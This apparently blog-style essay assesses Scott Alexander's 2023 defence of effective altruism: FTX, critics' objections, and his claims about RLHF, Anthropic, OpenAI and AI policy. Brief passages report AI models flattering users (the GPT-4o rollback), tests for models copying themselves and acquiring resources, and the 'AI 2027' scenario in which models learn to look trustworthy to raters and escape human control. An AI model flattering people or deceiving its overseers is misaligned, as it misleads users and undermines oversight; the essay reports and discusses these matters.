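Alexander thought the scandals were "comparatively minor" next to these numbers. He wrote that they were bad, but he wasn't sure they would "cancel out the effect of saving one life, let alone 200,000". Days later, in an entry dated 4 December 2023 on Astral Codex Ten's *Mistakes* page, he said he regretted that sentence and no longer stood by it, because a friend had convinced him it was an unfair exaggeration. He explained that people use various exchange rates between money and lives, but destroying $5–10 billion is pretty bad by all of them, and that fraud does further harm by damaging social trust.

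He didn't give a rate for converting money into lives, and the comparison depends heavily on it. American government agencies value a life at somewhat over $10 million when they decide which safety rules are worth their cost. At $10 million, a loss of $5–10 billion is as bad as 500 to 1,000 deaths. At GiveWell's estimate of $5,000 per life saved, the same money could have saved one to two million people, many more than the 200,000 on Alexander's list.

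The government rate seems closer to the right one. FTX's customers were not going to spend their savings on bed nets, so their loss is what the money was worth to them. That loss would equal the value of the 200,000 lives only if each life were worth $25,000 to $50,000, and almost nobody in a rich country would value a life so low. The customers have also recovered the dollar value of most of their claims, though not the coins' later gains. So the retraction removes the "one life" claim, but the comparison with 200,000 still holds unless the damage to trust was many times larger than the financial loss.

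Weighing lives saved against the scandals seems to conflict with what Alexander wrote after FTX collapsed, when he put law and morality ahead of improving the world, so that no amount of good could justify fraud. The two positions are compatible if the tally is used to judge the movement and not Bankman-Fried, and Alexander never suggested that bed nets excused the theft.

But Alexander also said that his first hundred priorities were protecting this "tiny precious cluster" of people and helping it grow. Reducing its mistakes came after that, and only if it didn't risk destroying the group and the good it does. This order seems strange, given that FTX had done the movement more harm than any critic had.

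### Is the charity work a distraction?

Critics often say that the bed nets are a respectable front for a movement that really cares about AI. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* later made a version of this charge. Alexander first replied with a joke. He said that if the critics were right, people should be doubly impressed, because effective altruists had matched a cure for AIDS while pursuing something else, and he asked why their more focused critics hadn't managed it.

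Alexander's serious reply was that movements are coalitions. The Democratic Party supports both gun control and abortion rights, and nobody thinks one is a ruse to sell the other. The same people tend to hold both views. Similarly, he argued, the few people who try to work out logically which problems matter most end up caring about malaria, pandemics and AI. He was proud of both the charity and the AI work, and didn't want readers to forgive the AI work for the sake of the charity.

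This answers the accusation of bad faith quite well, and later donations support him, since few people would spend so much to disguise their aims. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funds both causes. Its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) described the increase as a one-off that would nearly double the total it had committed to GiveWell's recommendations over the previous decade. It has also promised the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) any shares it receives from investing in AI and biosecurity companies, according to AMF's *Coefficient Giving supports AMF with significant gift*.

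Trusting the malaria work doesn't commit someone to trusting the AI work. The same habits of reasoning may produce both, but trials can check only the malaria work. One reader on Astral Codex Ten thought measurable results were the only lasting protection against scammers, and several liked the charity work but wanted nothing to do with the AI side.

### deBoer's shell game

The writer Freddie deBoer made a more basic objection in *The Effective Altruism Shell Game 2.0*. He argued that the movement's stated aim has no content, because everyone who sincerely tries to do good wants to do it well. He thought the ideas that are distinctive to the movement aren't good, and his examples were longtermism, arguments about whether termites are sentient, and a proposal to drive predators to extinction for the sake of their prey. He would drop the philosophy and keep the malaria prevention and the clean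 water, which he considered good but not distinctive to effective altruism.

Alexander answered in *Contra DeBoer On Movement Shell Games*, published the day after his defence. He offered a definition that he thought would exclude most people. An effective altruist gives away a fixed share of income, traditionally 10%, or works for a charity; thinks as hard about which charities matter most as a hedge fund manager thinks about stocks; and then actually does it. He guessed that fewer than one person in ten passes each test, so by multiplication fewer than one in a thousand would pass all three. When people told him they hated the movement's turn from mosquito nets to AI, he would ask whether they were donating to mosquito nets, and they almost never were.

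He compared the movement to Alcoholics Anonymous, since many alcoholics want to quit but only some join. He doubted he would give much without the pledge he had taken years earlier. Every year he meant to research charities, remembered on 27 December that he hadn't, and gave to whatever GiveWell ranked first.

The one-in-a-thousand figure is only a guess, but AMF's history supports the general point. AMF is older than the movement and raised about $1 million in 2005, though anyone could have given it more. In its 2026 financial year it raised $347 million, mostly from the single grant that GiveWell arranged. If everybody already wanted to do good effectively, it is hard to see why AMF needed GiveWell to raise that much.

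deBoer had a second complaint, which Alexander's reply barely touches. Grifters can hijack any movement, he wrote, but this one recruits in a way that is bound to produce them, because it offers people the chance to become celebrities by saving the world. In his defence Alexander had said that every party, company and religion has scandals, and that the more a movement does, the likelier it is that someone will go rogue. That treats Bankman-Fried as bad luck. If deBoer is right, more recruits and more money will bring more people like him.

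Alexander also worried that he was being a hypocrite. He gave effective altruism credit for its big successes, but he mostly criticised modern anti-racism for much smaller failures, even though anti-racism had ended slavery and segregation. His tentative solution was to judge a movement by what a little more support would do now. He thought an extra bed net did almost as much good in 2023 as in 2013. This test is sensible, but it makes the 200,000 lives less important to his case, because they count only as evidence of what the next dollar or recruit will do, and by 2023 many new recruits were going into AI.

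### "Against Learning From Dramatic Events"

Critics of both kinds wanted the movement to learn from its scandals. In January 2024 Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten that it should learn less than they thought. He described the "Sam Bankman-Fried thing" as the biggest disaster the movement had faced and the OpenAI affair as the second biggest, and observed that people had drawn opposite lessons from them:

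| Subject | After FTX | After OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A chief executive who seems deceptive | Call it out early, even without proof | Don't accuse anyone without proof |
| Boards | Every company needs a strong one | Strong boards are dangerous |
| Publicity | Stay quiet until a lawyer advises otherwise | Get your side out immediately |
| Ethics | Do the right thing instead of scheming | Play corporate politics or lose |

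Someone who learns as much as possible from each disaster will swing from one mistake to the opposite one. Alexander thought good judgement came from seeing many cases, and that a single case should change a person's views only slightly.

His worked example concerns pandemics that start with a laboratory accident. Suppose two theories are equally likely, and one gives a 33% chance of such a pandemic per decade while the other gives 10%. The forecast is the average, about 21%. If such a pandemic happens, the probability of the 33% theory rises to 0.33 / (0.33 + 0.10), or about 77%, because it gave the event a higher chance. The forecast then rises to 0.77 × 33% + 0.23 × 10%, or about 27.5%. If no such pandemic happens that decade, the forecast falls to about 20%. Anyone who would ban the research at 27.5% should probably ban it at 20% too, so it matters little whether Covid escaped from a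 laboratory.

The mathematics is correct, but the change is small because both theories already treat the event as fairly common. Someone might instead be 90% sure of a theory in which a huge fraud by a leading effective altruist has a 1% chance per decade, and give the other 10% to one in which the chance is 30%. One fraud would raise that person's forecast from about 4% to about 23%, nearly six times as high.

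A reader on Astral Codex Ten asked Alexander how many billion-dollar frauds motivated by effective altruism he had expected per decade, and complained that he had done this calculation for laboratory leaks but not for the case he felt defensive about. Alexander's post doesn't include such a number. In 2022, forecasters put FTX's chance of defaulting on customers at 1%, which suggests that most people's estimates would have been low.

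Alexander allowed for this in principle. He listed exceptions, including events so unlikely that even one should change a person's mind a lot (his example was learning that King Charles is a lizardman) and events that expose a flaw in their model of the world. FTX only partly fits the first exception. Crypto companies often failed and cheated people, so fraud at an exchange was not very surprising. It was more surprising that the culprit was the movement's most celebrated donor, and that by Ellison's account he had considered and rejected the usual utilitarian case for honesty.

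The exception for flawed models fits better. Many effective altruists had assumed that someone who shared their values and gave away his fortune was unlikely to be a crook, and that their leaders would notice if he were. Both assumptions were wrong, and the leaders failed to notice even though some of them had heard warnings from Bankman-Fried's former colleagues. Another of Alexander's exceptions may fit best. He wrote that if a spouse cheats at the first opportunity, that should change one's expectations a great deal. Bankman-Fried had made by far the largest fortune of anyone who took up earning to give, so he was the movement's first real test of what happens when someone follows that advice and succeeds on a vast scale.

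The lessons in the table also conflict less than they seem to. Silence is good advice for a man who may face trial, but it was bad advice for directors whom nobody had accused of a crime. Later testimony showed that OpenAI's directors had more evidence than the public knew, but they didn't present it when it could have helped them. One commenter drew the same lesson from both disasters, that effective altruists aren't very good at reasoning about institutions or acting within them. Two cases are weak evidence for that, but both support it, and by Alexander's own method people should become at least a little more confident in it.

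## The AI safety achievements he claimed, and what became of them

Eleven entries on Alexander's 2023 list concern AI, and none has a measure equivalent to GiveWell's cost per life saved. In his footnotes, Alexander mostly shows that effective altruists took part, often by counting the ones he recognised among a paper's authors or a company's founders.

### Research

The first AI entry is RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. In the version that Paul Christiano and colleagues published in 2017, people watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or a video game and picked the one closer to what they wanted. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score *r*, so that the predicted chance of a person preferring clip A to clip B was e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B)). A clip that scores one point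 higher should be preferred about 73% of the time. The system then practised until it earned high scores. OpenAI later applied the method to written answers, which helped turn a program that only continued text into ChatGPT.

Alexander described the authors as OpenAI's safety team, but three of the six worked at DeepMind. He wrote that at least two, including Christiano, identified as effective altruists, and that the first raters were volunteers from the movement and the rationalist community, though contractors did the rating in the main experiments. Other researchers had trained systems on human feedback before 2017. Somebody would probably have developed RLHF without the movement, perhaps a year or two later.

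Safety researchers disagree about whether RLHF did more good than harm. Its critics argue that it made chatbots pleasant enough to sell, and that ChatGPT's success drew huge sums into a race to build more powerful systems. One of Alexander's readers compared this to a Greek tragedy in which the hero fulfils the prophecy by trying to escape it. Critics also worry that RLHF trains models to please people, which can hide problems. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much, and said that an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings had probably contributed.

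Christiano defended the work in January 2023, arguing that companies would have adopted RLHF soon anyway and that having it early let researchers move on to the harder problems it leaves unsolved. If he is right, RLHF did little harm by speeding up AI development, but the movement also deserves less credit for it. If RLHF was "the key breakthrough behind ChatGPT", as Alexander called it, the achievement is greater, but so is the damage for anyone who thinks ChatGPT started a dangerous race.

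RLAIF uses an AI in place of the human raters. In the version Anthropic published in December 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, and a model then picks which of two answers fits them better. Alexander recognised at least eight effective altruists among the paper's roughly fifty authors. Anthropic kept developing the principles, which it calls a constitution, and people from the movement kept joining the work. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) described leaving the grantmaker after almost seven years to help design the constitution and character of Claude, Anthropic's model.

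In the same entry, Alexander credited effective altruism with the foundations of interpretability, the attempt to work out how a model reaches its answers from its internal numbers. He counted four members of Anthropic's interpretability team towards this, including its leader, Chris Olah. In 2024 the team identified millions of "features" inside a Claude model, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they turned that feature up, the model brought the bridge into almost every conversation. The practical results are more mixed. In March 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind reported that the tool behind such findings did worse than simpler methods at detecting harmful requests, and they cut back their work on it. Still, hardly anyone in AI safety thinks the world would be better off without interpretability, so this claim is easier to defend than the one about RLHF.

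### Promises from the companies

Alexander wrote that effective altruists had helped convince OpenAI to devote "20% of company resources" to aligning future superintelligences, AI systems far more capable than people. OpenAI had promised less. In July 2023 it announced a team under Sutskever and Jan Leike, another of the RLHF authors, and pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. That amount would shrink as a share of the total as the company bought more chips.

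The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team. Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to 20%, and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike moved to Anthropic to do similar work.

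The entry on testing held up better, though it also overstated what the companies had agreed to. The version on Astral Codex Ten says that major companies, including OpenAI, had agreed to "commit to the ARC Evals battery of tests" before releasing models. An excerpt a reader posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 30 November 2023 says they had agreed to "work with ARC Evals", which is closer to what had happened. ARC Evals, part of a nonprofit that Christiano had founded, had tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude for the ability to copy themselves and acquire money or computers, but no company had promised to hold back a model that failed.

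In December 2023 ARC Evals became an independent organisation called METR. AI companies wrote their own safety policies, including the tests and thresholds, while METR advised on some of the policies and examined many of the leading models. METR depends on the companies for access and can't stop a release, but it can criticise them in public. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, October 2026) discusses METR's questions about the methods behind a risk report.

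### Anthropic

Alexander claimed that effective altruists had helped found Anthropic, "a $30 billion company", and still had majority control of it. In a footnote, he says that several founders were effective altruists, that the first investors included Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried, and that most of the trustees controlling the company belonged to the movement. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold Bankman-Fried's stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which went towards repaying customers.

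Alexander was right about the trustees, the first five of whom included Christiano and the interim head of an Effective Ventures organisation. But the Long-Term Benefit Trust was gaining its right to choose Anthropic's directors in stages, and in November 2023 it could not yet choose a majority of the board. The movement had a great deal of influence over Anthropic, but did not yet have the control that Alexander claimed.

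Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, put the money raised at more than $81 billion and the initial valuation at $1.5 trillion, fifty times Alexander's figure. The company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading but had slipped closer to $1 trillion by 28 November, according to Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, set out who has the votes:

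| Holder | Votes on most matters | Directors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The seven co-founders, through one special share | 50.1% | Elect those the trust doesn't choose |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust, through another special share | None | Elects a majority |
| Ordinary shareholders | 49.9% between them | Can't decide any seat while the founders agree |
| Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None on their non-voting shares | None |

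If most of the founders can't agree, their share is voted in the same proportions as the ordinary shareholders' votes. Anthropic describes the trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI, and Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can stop some of the company's decisions.

The trust has been weaker in practice. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trust had the right to fill four of the seven board seats in early October 2026 but had left one vacant since May. This left the board with three directors chosen by the trust and three others, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The trust agreement was not public, so outsiders couldn't tell how shareholders might dissolve the trust.

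The trustees have also changed. Lichtenberg lists four, with one seat empty. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, was once a managing director of GiveWell. The others are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, none of whom is known as an effective altruist. Alexander's claim of majority control could now be true only if one counts enough of the founders as members of the movement.

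Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told Wired in March 2025 that she didn't identify with the term "effective altruism" and thought it somewhat outdated. She is married to Holden Karnofsky, the co-founder of GiveWell, who had joined Anthropic by then. Alexander couldn't tell whether her brother Dario was an effective altruist, but Dario was an early signer of the Giving What We Can pledge. Nolan writes that many of Anthropic's early employees came from the movement. The founders may just dislike the label, which became a liability after FTX.

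The founders' money may matter more to the movement than what they call themselves. Each has about 240 million ordinary shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. At the offer price of $83 a share, the seven pledges come to roughly $110 billion, several times Bankman-Fried's fortune at its peak. The founders can give it to any cause, but if much of it goes to effective altruist ones, the movement will again depend on a few people whose wealth comes from one company. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement is already too close to AI companies.

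The most bitter of these disputes is over whether founding Anthropic was a good idea. The company says it wants a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety measures. There is some evidence that they do, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published safety policies within eight months of Anthropic's first one in September 2023. The strictest part of that original policy committed Anthropic to pause if its precautions fell behind its models, but in February 2026 the company dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally.

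*The MisAnthropic Statement*, published the day before the share sale, declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accused the company of racing to build self-improving AI, which Anthropic itself warns could escape human control, while using its reputation for safety to win over investors and the public. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, led the effort. Hiscott and Hendrycks counted more than 1,000 signatories, whom the center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) called a "rare coalition".

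The signers were an odd group. They included Nate Soares, who runs the institute Yudkowsky founded and wants to halt the race to superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who wants AI to go faster. Some object mainly to Anthropic's branding or lobbying, so the number of signers is weak evidence of whether the company has made AI more dangerous. Geoffrey Irving's signature is more significant because he worked on two of the achievements Alexander listed. He helped OpenAI apply RLHF to language models and later became chief scientist of Britain's AI Safety Institute.

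Some safety researchers go further than the statement. Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely to get everyone killed. Mowshowitz is more divided. He thinks Anthropic looks great if the dangers are hard to address but its methods can handle them, and that things look grim for everyone if the dangers are much harder than that. On this view, a company can be the best available and still not be good enough. This leaves open whether the other companies would have moved more slowly without Anthropic.

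### Governments and the public

Alexander was more cautious about Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. He wrote that effective altruists had "probably" helped, and that he had no secret knowledge. The order required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training and share the results of safety tests. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. A federal testing institute set up after the order survived, but the Trump administration removed "safety" from its name.

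By late 2026 the argument had moved to new legislation, on which Anthropic was itself lobbying. Mowshowitz judged a leaked draft bill from the company "not clearly superior to passing nothing", because it would have overridden so much state law. Alexander had also listed Politico's accusation that effective altruists had taken over Washington, but any results of such a takeover did not outlast the next election.

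Of the political entries on Alexander's list, Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce has accomplished the most. The government had already turned it into the AI Safety Institute by the time his post appeared, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It was still testing the leading companies' models in late 2026, after a change of government.

In his last AI entry, Alexander says that the movement "won the PR war", because 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That phrase comes from a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023 and that Altman and Dario Amodei both signed. Respondents could agree with it without giving anything up. Pew Research Center has asked a more neutral question for years, and the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI was 52% in 2023 and 50%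 in 2025. Concern is widespread, but it rose before the autumn of 2023 and then changed little.

Alexander also credited the movement with founding the field of AI safety and building it up until scientists like Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio endorsed its concerns. Yudkowsky's institute dates from 2000, about a decade before effective altruism took shape, so the claim holds only because Alexander treated the two communities as one. In the discussion of *The AI people have been right a lot*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one sceptic doubted that spreading the idea was much of an achievement, since *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* had already done so. But years of funding and argument plausibly helped persuade leading AI researchers to sign warnings, which the films had not done.

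### Influence or benefit

Most of these entries show that effective altruists became important in AI, but not whether this made the world safer. Two members of the Effective Altruism Forum counted how many of the eleven entries were really about gaining power. One counted three and the other eight. They disagreed, for example, about the entry on founding the field. The first compared it to saying that Karl Marx founded communism, which describes creating something, regardless of who has power now. The other replied that people who fear the movement could do harm in the way communism did would see much of the AI list as cause for worry.

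Eli Lifland, a forecaster who works on AI, made a related objection in a comment on the Astral Codex Ten post on 1 December 2023. He agreed that the movement had done some very good things, but did not think Alexander had shown that it was good on balance. RLHF and Anthropic were both controversial among people who work on AI safety. He found the OpenAI board seats more confusing, because Alexander listed them as an achievement and then counted the board's actions as one of the movement's two big failures. Alexander had credited the movement with "majority control" of OpenAI for a weekend, although only two of the four directors who removed Altman had ties to the movement.

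Lifland then worked out what the malaria numbers mean for someone who puts AI first. About 8 billion people are alive, so if people not yet born are given no weight, saving 200,000 lives is worth as much as cutting the risk of extinction by 0.0025% (200,000 / 8 billion), or one in 40,000. If future people together matter 100 times as much as everyone alive today, the equivalent cut is about one in four million. Lifland thought the attempt to fire Altman had arguably changed the risk by more than 0.0025%, though he couldn't say in which direction.

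Nobody can measure a change that small, so the calculation doesn't show that the board crisis outweighed the bed nets. But it does show that, on this view, the bed nets count for so little that almost any AI entry could outweigh them, for good or ill. The verdict on the movement then depends on the disputes over RLHF and Anthropic. This isn't a fringe view among effective altruists. Lifland cited a 2019 survey in which the movement's leaders wanted 54% of resources to go to long-term causes and 24% to short-term ones. In a 2023 survey of staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism, 23 of 30 thought the existential risk from AI should be a top priority.

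Ben West, then the Centre's interim head, replied that readers would have "completely bounced off" a post written in those terms. He took Alexander to be telling people like the journalist Ezra Klein that effective altruism looks good even on their own assumptions, and saw nothing wrong with arguing from premises one doesn't share. But he thought Alexander should have warned that the post wasn't for readers who believe small changes in existential risk outweigh nearly everything else.

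Lifland mostly agreed about the audience, but he distinguished putting a movement's case in terms outsiders accept from making a new case its own leaders would reject. He thought Alexander's post was somewhere in between, and too close to the second, because many leading effective altruists might not accept the comparison it relied on. The title presented the post as a defence of effective altruism in general, and longtermists were sharing it without any caveat. Lifland thought the movement had more likely than not done good.

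West's reply works well for the malaria figures, which don't depend on any view about AI, but less well for the AI entries. Alexander wrote there that he believed in a serious risk of human extinction from AI within decades, and that the movement had "done a great job" on it. Given his own premises, he needed to argue that RLHF and Anthropic had reduced the danger, but he barely tried to. He included a post in which Altman credited Yudkowsky with doing more than anyone to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence, but didn't discuss whether speeding it up was good. He also left out Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, which some in the movement regard as a serious mistake.

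### What he has written since

In April 2025 Alexander, Lifland and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario with two endings. In one of them, competition between American and Chinese AI projects leads to human extinction. In the scenario, RLHF and similar training do not prevent this, because the models learn to look trustworthy to the people who rate them. A reader of the scenario would find it hard to still regard building a leading AI company as an obvious achievement.

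He doesn't seem to have revised the AI entries, however. Astral Codex Ten's *Sitemap* (2026) lists posts up to mid-April with titles like "Every Debate On Pausing AI" and "The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic", but none that refers to the achievements he listed in 2023. The clearest change is in *What Deontological Bars?* (2026), which returns to the question he faced after FTX of when hard rules should override attempts to do good. In a passage that *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs* quotes, he describes a split within AI safety between people who want to help "the least irresponsible AI labs" win the race and people who want to pause or ban the research. In 2023 he had listed Anthropic among the movement's successes without mentioning that anyone in AI safety objected.
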